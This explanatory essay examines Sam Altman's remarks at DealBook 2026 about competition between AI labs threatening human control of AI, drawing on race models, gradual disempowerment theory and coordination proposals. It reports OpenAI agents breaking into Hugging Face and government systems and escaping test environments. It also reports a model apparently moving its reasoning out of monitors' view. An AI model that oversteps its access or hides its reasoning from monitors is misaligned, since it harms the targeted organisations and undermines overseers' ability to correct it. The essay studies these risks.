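# Sam Altman on competition as an obstacle to keeping humans in control of AI

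## What did Altman say at DealBook about rivals and human control?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Wednesday 18 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appeared together at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference in New York. They discussed the chipmaker Nvidia, company valuations and OpenAI's plans for the stock market, as Constantin reported in *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (2026). They also discussed whether people will keep making the decisions that shape society as AI grows more capable. Altman said people should, but he thinks the hard part is ensuring that they do, given the pressure on AI companies and what their rivals may try.

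Altman and Brockman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, and stayed there until 2019, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. Brockman had dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer, and he later held the same post at OpenAI, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Brockman owns OpenAI equity worth at least $30 billion and Altman owns none, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of New York Times coverage. Altman therefore has no OpenAI shares of his own at stake when he talks about pressure on AI companies, though he faces many other pressures as chief executive.

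OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. People at these companies think seriously about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described a night in mid-2023 that he and a colleague spent at the office after some early research results, trying to take in that they would live to see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Pachocki also wrote about how to pace recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

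A transfer of control to AI is a change after which AI systems, rather than people, make the decisions that shape society. It could be gradual or sudden, deliberate or accidental. For example, a government that came to depend on AI advice it couldn't judge would have moved some way towards such a transfer, even if no minister had proposed it.

### The answer about control

Altman began by saying that he increasingly hears in Silicon Valley that control will or should pass to AI. He and Brockman agree that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

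Calling a transfer of control to AI a "terrible idea" is a reply only to people who recommend it. Someone who expects the transfer to happen whether or not anybody wants it can agree that it is a terrible idea and still be just as sure that it is coming. Altman seems to have allowed for this, because he also said that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Winning the argument against people who recommend a transfer would not prevent an accidental one.

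According to secondhand accounts, Altman said it is still an open question how to keep people in control, given all the pressure and what other companies may try. Competition seems to have come up only in that one clause of his answer. The accounts are good enough for discussing the gist of his remarks, but not for an argument that depends on his exact wording.

Another exchange in the same session is better documented. An interviewer asked Altman about safety practices at Anthropic, whose shares were due to begin trading the next day. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he answered, as Katz reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026). He then called "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and said the moment called for more caution.

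"Fog of war" is a military term for not knowing what the other side is doing. In AI, it means each lab trains its models without a clear view of how careful the others are. So Altman was complaining about both the race and the labs' poor view of each other. The second problem may be easier to improve, since a lab could show outsiders more of its safety work without giving up its place in the race.

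According to 凤凰网's summary, Altman said that putting safety first has to be balanced against advancing the technology, and that OpenAI could not please everyone. If the company simply kept accelerating, he said, people would beg it not to kill them all. He also defended iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from how they behave, saying that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. He counted among the lessons some recent failures in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into several companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and into government systems.

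### What reporters added

Some of what readers took from the session came from the people who wrote about it. Katz led with Altman not knowing whether Anthropic's approach is safe, and placed this alongside Anthropic's coming share sale. The lead is accurate but leaves out half of the reply, in which Altman said that Anthropic knew just as little about OpenAI. In the words Katz quoted, Altman did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific.

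凤凰网's writer similarly took the remark about reality to mean that only real-world tests can reveal the risks. That is a stronger claim than Altman reportedly made. The same article says that two days before DealBook, OpenAI announced it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models, to carry out safety evaluations. OpenAI would have little reason to do that if it thought only real-world use could reveal the risks.

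The accounts include little about coordination between labs. Katz reports that Altman called for shared safety standards and caution, but neither EconoTimes nor 凤凰网 reported that he offered a plan onstage for getting rivals to adopt such standards. 凤凰网 mentions as background that OpenAI and other AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement to assess risks and work with outside evaluators, but doesn't attribute this to Altman. A full transcript might include more, but on the present evidence Altman raised the problem at DealBook without proposing a solution. Twelve days later, he and Brockman called on labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

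### Where Altman and Brockman differ

Altman volunteered that he and Brockman differ somewhat over the risks and over the steps needed to prevent a loss of human control. He said they talk through these differences and work towards a shared position. EconoTimes does not report which of them is more worried, or about what.

The two men agree that giving society over to AI would be a terrible idea, but hardly any of a lab's practical decisions depend on that. They mostly depend on what the two disagree about, which is how large the danger is and what would reduce it. Those questions affect how long a lab tests a model before release and whether it holds the model back when a competitor is about to ship. Brockman's opinion carries weight inside the company. Altman said at the same event that Brockman's work had shifted from writing code in the early years to managing OpenAI.

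Brockman spoke more about practice. According to 凤凰网's summary, he said that models are now capable enough to force the company to think about safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in a new way, and he described this as a large cultural change across the industry. According to secondhand accounts, he also said that monitoring AI systems will need new techniques.

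Recent evidence from outside the interview also supports taking the point about monitoring seriously. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this only works if the model does its reasoning there. Safety researchers believe that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind. Such changes matter for human control because people who cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions may be unable to tell when to overrule it, even if they keep the formal right to do so.

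### The November post on X and earlier statements

Two weeks earlier, Altman had argued in a post on X that people must keep control over AI development and superintelligence, and warned against surrendering decision-making power to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). Altman thinks losing control of the future is one of two ways AI could go "really wrong", according to the account of the post in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*.

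At DealBook, Altman treated the principle in the post as something he and Brockman already agreed on. He then said who disagrees with it and what makes it hard to uphold.

The phrase that TechRadar took for its headline raises a problem for Altman's defence of iterative deployment. Learning from mistakes works when someone can still correct them. Engineers can investigate and fix a break-in by an AI agent, but people who had lost the power to make society's decisions would be unable to reverse that loss. Altman could reply that smaller failures will come first, and that releasing systems in stages reveals them while the damage is still small. This is a reasonable hope if the transfer of power is gradual. It is a much weaker defence against a sudden transfer, which is usually thought possible because of recursive self-improvement.

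Earlier in the year, in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman had warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in ...* (2026). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said in that interview. This concern differs from the one he raised at DealBook. On a literal reading of the DealBook remark, people would be in control even if five executives directed all the AI systems, which is the outcome he had warned about in August. The DealBook reports do not show him saying whom he meant by "people", although the August interview suggests that he means the public at large.

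His September comments are more relevant to competition. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quoted him as suspecting that companies like his would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". If that were true of every frontier lab, none would outrun its own safeguards, and little of the problem he described in November would remain. The two statements are consistent if in September he was predicting what the technology would require, and in November he was worried that some company would not wait for progress on safety. Or he may have become less confident by November.

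### What other companies might try

Altman's remark about other companies can be read in two ways, and it is unclear from the published accounts which he meant. He may have been thinking of a company that sets out to put AI in charge, which would fit his opening remarks about people in Silicon Valley who advocate handing control to AI. Or he may have been thinking of companies that don't want this but feel pressure to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival may otherwise get ahead. His comment about the race dynamic fits the second reading better.

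*AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*, published by EconoTimes on 27 November 2026, reports that Altman, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei all believe humans should keep authority over society's future. They disagree about whether people could surrender that authority or become unable to exercise it. Public statements are easy to make, and EconoTimes' DealBook report does not name anyone Altman had in mind as an advocate of handing that authority to AI. But if leading figures at three large AI companies reject doing so, any rival who deliberately seeks it is probably elsewhere, and the pressure among the three needs a different explanation.

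The remedy also depends on which reading is right. If a company doesn't want people in charge, an agreement among labs that do would have little effect on it, and stopping it would take a government or some other means of compulsion. If the labs share the goal and mainly fear being overtaken, an agreement might be enough, provided each could see that the others were keeping to it.

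## How could competition between companies take control away from people?

Even labs that all want people to stay in charge could lose control of AI by competing with each other. To keep up, each might spend less on safety and leave more of its research to AI, until one of them accidentally builds a system that nobody can control. People could also lose control through deliberate decisions outside the labs. Firms and governments might hand more and more choices to AI because those that refuse fall behind, without anyone intending the overall result.

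### How racing makes labs less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the accident, in which several teams compete to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI, and some enmity towards the others, which is how much it minds losing to them. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).

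Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

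Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

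s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by skipping precautions to overtake it. The highest safety level is 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by dropping its safety level to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the technology stays the same but the teams mind losing less, so that enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

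Racing also leaves both teams worse off by their own standards. If both had taken every precaution in the first example, the leader would still have won, and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, compared with the 0.4 and 0.2 they get by racing. This is the strongest reason to think an agreement could help, since neither team would have to sacrifice anything for the other.

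These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't estimates for real labs. The model also assumes that every bit of safety slows a lab down by the same amount. But some safety work makes a product better, because customers want AI that does what they ask, so a lab has a commercial reason to do that work even in a race. The model fits best where precautions only add delay, such as further testing of an AI system that already seems to work.

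### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

Altman complained at DealBook that labs can't see what their rivals are doing. In this model, though, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for three levels of knowledge, which produce these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What teams know | Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 |
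|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When capabilities vary more widely, skill matters more and risk-taking matters less. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. If they know everyone's, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, which can happen among strong teams too, so full knowledge is the most dangerous case in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, knowing only one's own capability is more dangerous than full knowledge. That column is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises the more teams know.

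These results don't refute Altman, because they are about capabilities and he was answering a question about a rival's safety practices. Knowledge of capabilities can also help if labs can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that stops holding back can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model each team chooses only once, so no team can hold back on condition that the others do. Knowing that a rival is close, which makes a lab nervous when there is no agreement, helps it check that the rival is keeping to one.

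### Taking people out of the research

A lab can also move faster by letting AI do more of its research. According to Fortune (2026), people who work on safety are divided over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Some hope that AI systems will find new ways to make AI follow human intentions. Many experts fear that this work won't keep up with the growth in other abilities, and that AI will advance beyond people's ability to control it.

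Competition could push AI labs to drop human checking. If AI systems design and run the experiments, the slowest step may be waiting for a person to understand the results, and a lab that keeps this step will move more slowly than one that drops it. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand much of the research over to AI, with people eventually doing little more than reading results and reviewing reports.

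Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the change seems well under way. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's codebase as of June, according to EconoTimes, and over 90% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). By November, Anthropic was producing new versions of its models at twice its historical rate. In its filing for a share sale, the company called the way each generation of models speeds up the next a "closed loop", EconoTimes also reported.

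These figures show people quickly giving up one part of the work, writing code, though a researcher who no longer writes it may still choose every experiment. Anthropic said in early November that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model alone, without substantial human oversight and understanding, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). It will be hard for the company to keep to that position if a rival decides otherwise.

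### How much of the danger comes from the race?

Labs might rush even without rivals, because a powerful AI is worth more to them now than in five years. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate this impatience from the effects of competition. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

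The three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the same pace for all three, chosen to give the labs the best total result, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. A milder rule that delayed them by at most a year would still leave a 47% chance.

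Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the delay must remove 0.25% of accumulated hazard, which reflects only the labs' impatience. For a racing lab, the figure is about 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

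The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the calculation can't show that real labs race this hard. It does show that, without the prize, impatience and unshared risk would be too weak to explain such a race.

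The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the method. It is about 91% if the contest is the first cause Gan removes from the model and 39% if it is the second, which averages about 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. Competition is an important cause in every version, but its exact share is very uncertain.

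The case for slowing down also depends on safety researchers learning during the extra time. In Gan's model, they keep learning while capability research slows, so each new level of AI is less dangerous when it arrives. Without that learning, delay only means more months of living with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

There is less evidence about how people behave in such races. *Racing to the Precipice* has no experiment, and the existing experiments are games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything it has earned. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Leading language models played more extreme strategies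 than people, whose choices varied more.

That result might matter if labs start taking strategic advice from their own models. It is much less relevant to Altman's concern, because an accident in this game ruins only the company that took the risk, while a catastrophic loss of control would also hurt the careful companies and everybody else.

### Can a leader afford to slow down?

In a unilateral pause, one lab slows down or stops while its rivals continue. In the 2013 model, a leader can be fully cautious if its lead is large compared with the enmity between labs. But a pause uses up that lead, and the model doesn't cover what happens next.

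Fudenberg and Koh model two competing firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on keeping AI under control, rises at a steady speed g. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

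A firm that slows down to keep pace with the threshold gives up a speed of 1 − g, and it loses less profit growth if its rival slows down too. In that case, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β), because the firm makes less progress but is also hurt less by its rival's. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses the full (1 − g)α.

In one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, slowing down costs a firm 0.5 if both firms do it and 1 if it does so alone. The effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is, is 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, so it races from the start. Yet two firms that start level at the threshold would both do better if both held back.

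If the hazard were below 0.5, the firms would race whatever they expected of each other. If it were above 1, racing without restraint would no longer be an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. So a leader has reason to slow down alone if the danger is great enough and the leader believes it is. But a leader may not believe it, since even within OpenAI, Altman and Brockman disagree about the risks.

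Slowing down early also helps. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, the leading lab in Fudenberg and Koh's model prefers to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up. Labs might then refuse to pause when outsiders most want them to.

In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, whether its rivals speed up or slow down depends on how large the prize is. In the main scenario, with three labs, they barely react. If one lab slows down a lot, the others slow down part of the way. The world gets some benefit, but much less than if the same limit applied to everyone. These results partly answer the common objection that if the leader paused, rivals would simply take its place.

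Labs sometimes act alone. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had its own pause in 2026 and that Amodei has described steps Anthropic took unilaterally. These cases weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they don't show that a lab would hold back for long if doing so meant losing the lead.

Governments face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. W corresponds to enmity in the 2013 model. When W is small, losing safely is nearly as good as winning, so a country has little reason to accept extra danger to win.

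### Does talk of a race create one?

Enmity and the value of winning depend partly on what people believe, so leaders who keep describing AI as a race might be helping to create one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses self-fulfilling beliefs about AI more generally, using the example of a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound.

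The comparison fits one part of Fudenberg and Koh's results well. When the danger is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable. Each firm should do what it expects its rival to do, so what leaders say about each other could decide the outcome. When the danger is low, the firms race even if their leaders speak kindly of each other.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says companies and countries also race because each thinks AI will give it power and trusts itself most to use that power well. Aguirre thinks they won't get that power, because a superhuman AI would absorb power rather than grant it to its builders. A lab that came to agree would have less reason to fear that a rival would gain power by winning, but more reason to fear the rival's AI itself.

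Public language about the race changed in September 2026. Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that racing ahead "at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But the labs were mostly asking governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint. In the same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Talk of a race probably makes it worse, but companies would still have a commercial incentive to race if the talk stopped.

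### How people could give control away

Control could also pass to AI without any accident in a lab. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. It attributes this partly to voting and consumer choice, but puts more weight on the fact that economies and states need people. Firms need workers, whose wages also make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. This dependence gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it.

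Competition could remove that need one decision at a time. For example, a wholesaler's managers might approve every large order, while a rival lets AI place its orders at once and gets better prices. The wholesaler can then copy the rival or lose customers. If it copies the rival, its managers have less to decide, even though nobody at either firm wanted people to lose influence over trade. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to spread from routine tasks to investment and resource allocation, until firms that insist on strict human oversight can no longer compete.

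The change would then become harder to reverse. People who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, so human workers become a worse alternative to AI. As wages fall, people have less money to spend and firms have less reason to serve them. States face the same pressure, since a government that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that gives more power to AI.

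A government could try to help by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in this too, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their work or taxes. They compare it with countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits.

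Other writers describe much the same process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says companies could replace human managers with AI decision-makers because those that refused would immediately be at an economic disadvantage. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that see human judgment as slow and expensive and remove it, while people keep the right to vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before AI replaces people, they will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work expresses different values, important work could gradually move away from what people want while people still take part in it.

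Some people think this is already happening. O'Shei (2026) replied to Altman's November post in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, arguing that software developers who refuse to use AI tools will lose their jobs to colleagues who use them. O'Shei gives no data but identifies a weakness in Altman's position. Altman opposes handing control to AI, but his company sells the tools that developers would risk their jobs by refusing.

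Jedlička makes the most direct reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, objecting that in its account every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without any serious opposition. Real people strike, protest, form parties and pass laws. New technologies have always met such resistance, and it has often changed their course.

This is a good objection to any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but a weaker reason to stop worrying, because competition also makes resistance riskier. A firm that keeps people in charge while its rivals don't may go bankrupt, and a country that does so may fear for its security. Resistance would work best if it produced rules for all competitors at once, since nobody would then fall behind by obeying them. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the problem and coordinate, and thought they might fail because firms would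 use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Neither side has the data to settle this yet.

In a second reply, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this and still worry about what happens when politicians depend on AI to write laws and explain what they mean. The two sides disagree about whether votes would still change anything.

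*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a stricter test, under which people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost their influence and had no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or handing it decisions for a while isn't enough. Firms that automate purchasing and labs that let AI write code are a long way from that point, but they may be making it harder for people to regain influence later, for example by letting go of those who know how to do the work.

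### The case for competition

Competition may also protect people, because a single dominant AI company could itself take control away from them. OpenAI made this argument after the Hugging Face break-in, writing that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic structure of society. Altman gave a similar warning in August. When companies compete, customers and governments can switch to a rival, and an employee who objects to one lab's conduct can join another. Critics of government intervention warn that limits on AI could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.

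But Armstrong and colleagues found in their model of an AI race that adding teams usually raises the danger, and they suggested encouraging teams to merge. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These results could be used to argue for a single lab, which would reduce the risk of an accident but give enormous power to whoever ran it.

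Gan's common rule avoids much of this trade-off by bringing the risk down to 6% with all three labs still in business. The labs could still compete over price, reliability and service while sharing a limit on how fast they make AI more capable. They would have to deal with antitrust law and find ways to check on each other, but they would not have to merge.

Having several companies may prevent one executive from ruling over everybody else, but it does much less to stop people from handing decisions to AI. Five rival firms can all sell AI that replaces human judgment. Competition between them lowers the price and gives no firm a reason to keep people involved in decisions that its customers want to automate.

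### Where Altman, Amodei and Wang disagree

Altman talks mostly about whether to hand control to AI, while Wang, at Meta, is more worried about whether people will be able to choose. According to EconoTimes, Wang argued in an essay on 22 November that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to steer AI. 凤凰网 reported that he finds it hard to imagine people controlling this process if nothing limits it. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Sunil, 2026) described the essay as a call for urgent action on safety.

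In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that executives at other AI companies were objecting to a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

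Amodei is happy for AI to do particular jobs, such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs and writing whole pieces of software, but he thinks efficiency or safety could never make it legitimate for AI to govern a society. He also said that recursive self-improvement may need limits, which is close to Wang's view of the danger of losing control by accident.

His distinction is clear enough for any single task, but it protects less well against gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence because AI has taken over thousands of separate jobs, each of which looked harmless to automate. Lovely (2026) makes a related objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with a project to replace people with machines that nobody voted for. Amodei could answer that a democracy is free to regulate or welcome automation,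 but that answer works only if voters still have a real say by the time they want to use it.

According to EconoTimes, the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that any of this is close, because AI still fails at many routine tasks that children can do. If he is right, there is more time to set limits, though firms can start automating their decisions without superintelligence.

Amodei also accused his competitors of posturing about human control while selling much the same thing as Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, he said that every company releases models that automate more and more tasks, and that every company claims to understand the risks and guard against them. He meant this as a defence of Anthropic, but it is also some of the better evidence for Altman's point about competition, because three companies whose leaders disagree about where the danger lies are all building products that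 do more of people's work.

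## What coordination has Altman proposed?

Altman gave no plan for coordination at DealBook, but he had been suggesting ways to restrain the whole industry since 2023. He made some of these proposals alone, some with colleagues, and others came from OpenAI as a company. They differ in what they would limit and who would enforce the limit.

### A yearly limit and an inspectorate

On 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers would need some degree of coordination. They suggested that major governments could set up a project for many existing efforts to join, or that the developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grows each year.

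The three men also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find large projects. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules such an agency might one day impose, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

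A yearly limit deals with competition fairly directly, because a lab that keeps to it knows its rivals can't race ahead. But the limit doesn't depend on whether safety research is keeping up. Labs could obey it while their safeguards fell further behind each year, or have to wait even though their safeguards were excellent. The 2026 proposals avoid both problems by tying progress to evidence of safety, but somebody has to judge that evidence.

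The post also argued against simply stopping, on the grounds that this would take something like a global surveillance regime. Even that might fail, it said, because building superintelligence gets cheaper each year and the number of groups trying is growing fast. The same trend is a problem for the agency the post proposed. Each year more groups could afford to cross whatever threshold the agency monitored, so a limit is easiest to enforce while only a few labs can reach it.

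By April 2026, Altman was writing about coordination as something needed at particular times. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to make sure they had solved serious safety problems before it went further. He didn't explain what would start such a period or who could declare it over. He also wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves.

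### Three weeks in September

OpenAI called for coordination much more insistently in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described the company in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* as looking for someone else to impose a slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, reportedly called for mandatory national rules at about the same time.

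A mandatory rule appeals to a company that worries about its rivals because the rule also binds labs that would never sign a voluntary agreement. But a national rule applies only within one country, so an American law could hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to the same standard without restricting a lab in China.

Three days later, Altman's competitor Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman quickly backed him, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). OpenAI's own proposal followed on 21 September.

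That proposal was a company paper, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It deals first with recursive self-improvement and then with international standards, where OpenAI asked for two things:

- a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI complement each other
- common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents, so that countries and companies can act together.

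OpenAI also wanted the United States to lead this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, wrote that the request covered both frontier AI and AI that improves itself.

Compatible national standards would matter most to a lab that operates in many countries. Suppose Britain and Japan each require tests of whether a model can break into computer networks. If the tests are compatible, a lab can run them once and show both governments the results. Otherwise it has to run two sets, and neither government can easily tell whether a model that passed abroad would have passed at home. It would then be hard for governments to know whether foreign labs were being careful, which they need to know before they restrain their own.

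Common measurements would do something similar for the labs. One lab may call a model low-risk after a week of testing, another after two months. Without a shared test, a lab that wants to match its rivals' caution can't tell how cautious they are. Altman later made a similar complaint about the "fog of war".

When one lab's agents escape from a test environment, other labs may be using a similar environment with the same weakness. Reporting the incident quickly would let them fix the weakness before their own agents found it. But labs have reasons to keep quiet, because a report embarrasses the company that files it and may reveal how its systems work. A rule requiring every lab to report incidents would reduce the disadvantage for honest labs.

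A lab could take every agreed test, publish the results and report every accident without slowing down. The first of the paper's three goals for OpenAI includes building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. So the company was asking for standards on self-improving AI, not a halt, while working hard to build it. That isn't hypocritical, since anyone who expects to build something dangerous has good reason to want rules for it.

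### Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September, Altman spoke to the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France, reportedly the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he largely agreed with the previous speaker, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but named only two main dangers where Bengio had named three. The first was that people could lose control of the future to AI, and the second was that a few people or companies could gain too much power through it.

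Altman went further than the company paper, telling the Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Most safety testing happens after a model is trained, when the lab has already spent the money and has a product it wants to sell. A model can also do damage before its release, as agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A check before training would come early enough to prevent both problems. It would also be harder to pass, because the lab would have to predict how a system will behave before anyone has seen it.

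He also said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Nobody can show that a new and very capable model has no chance of causing a catastrophe, so taken literally, his statement would rule out training one. The "strong case" he asked for is a weaker standard, because a strong case can still be wrong. If governments turned his speech into rules, they would have to decide how much doubt a strong case may leave, including whether a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

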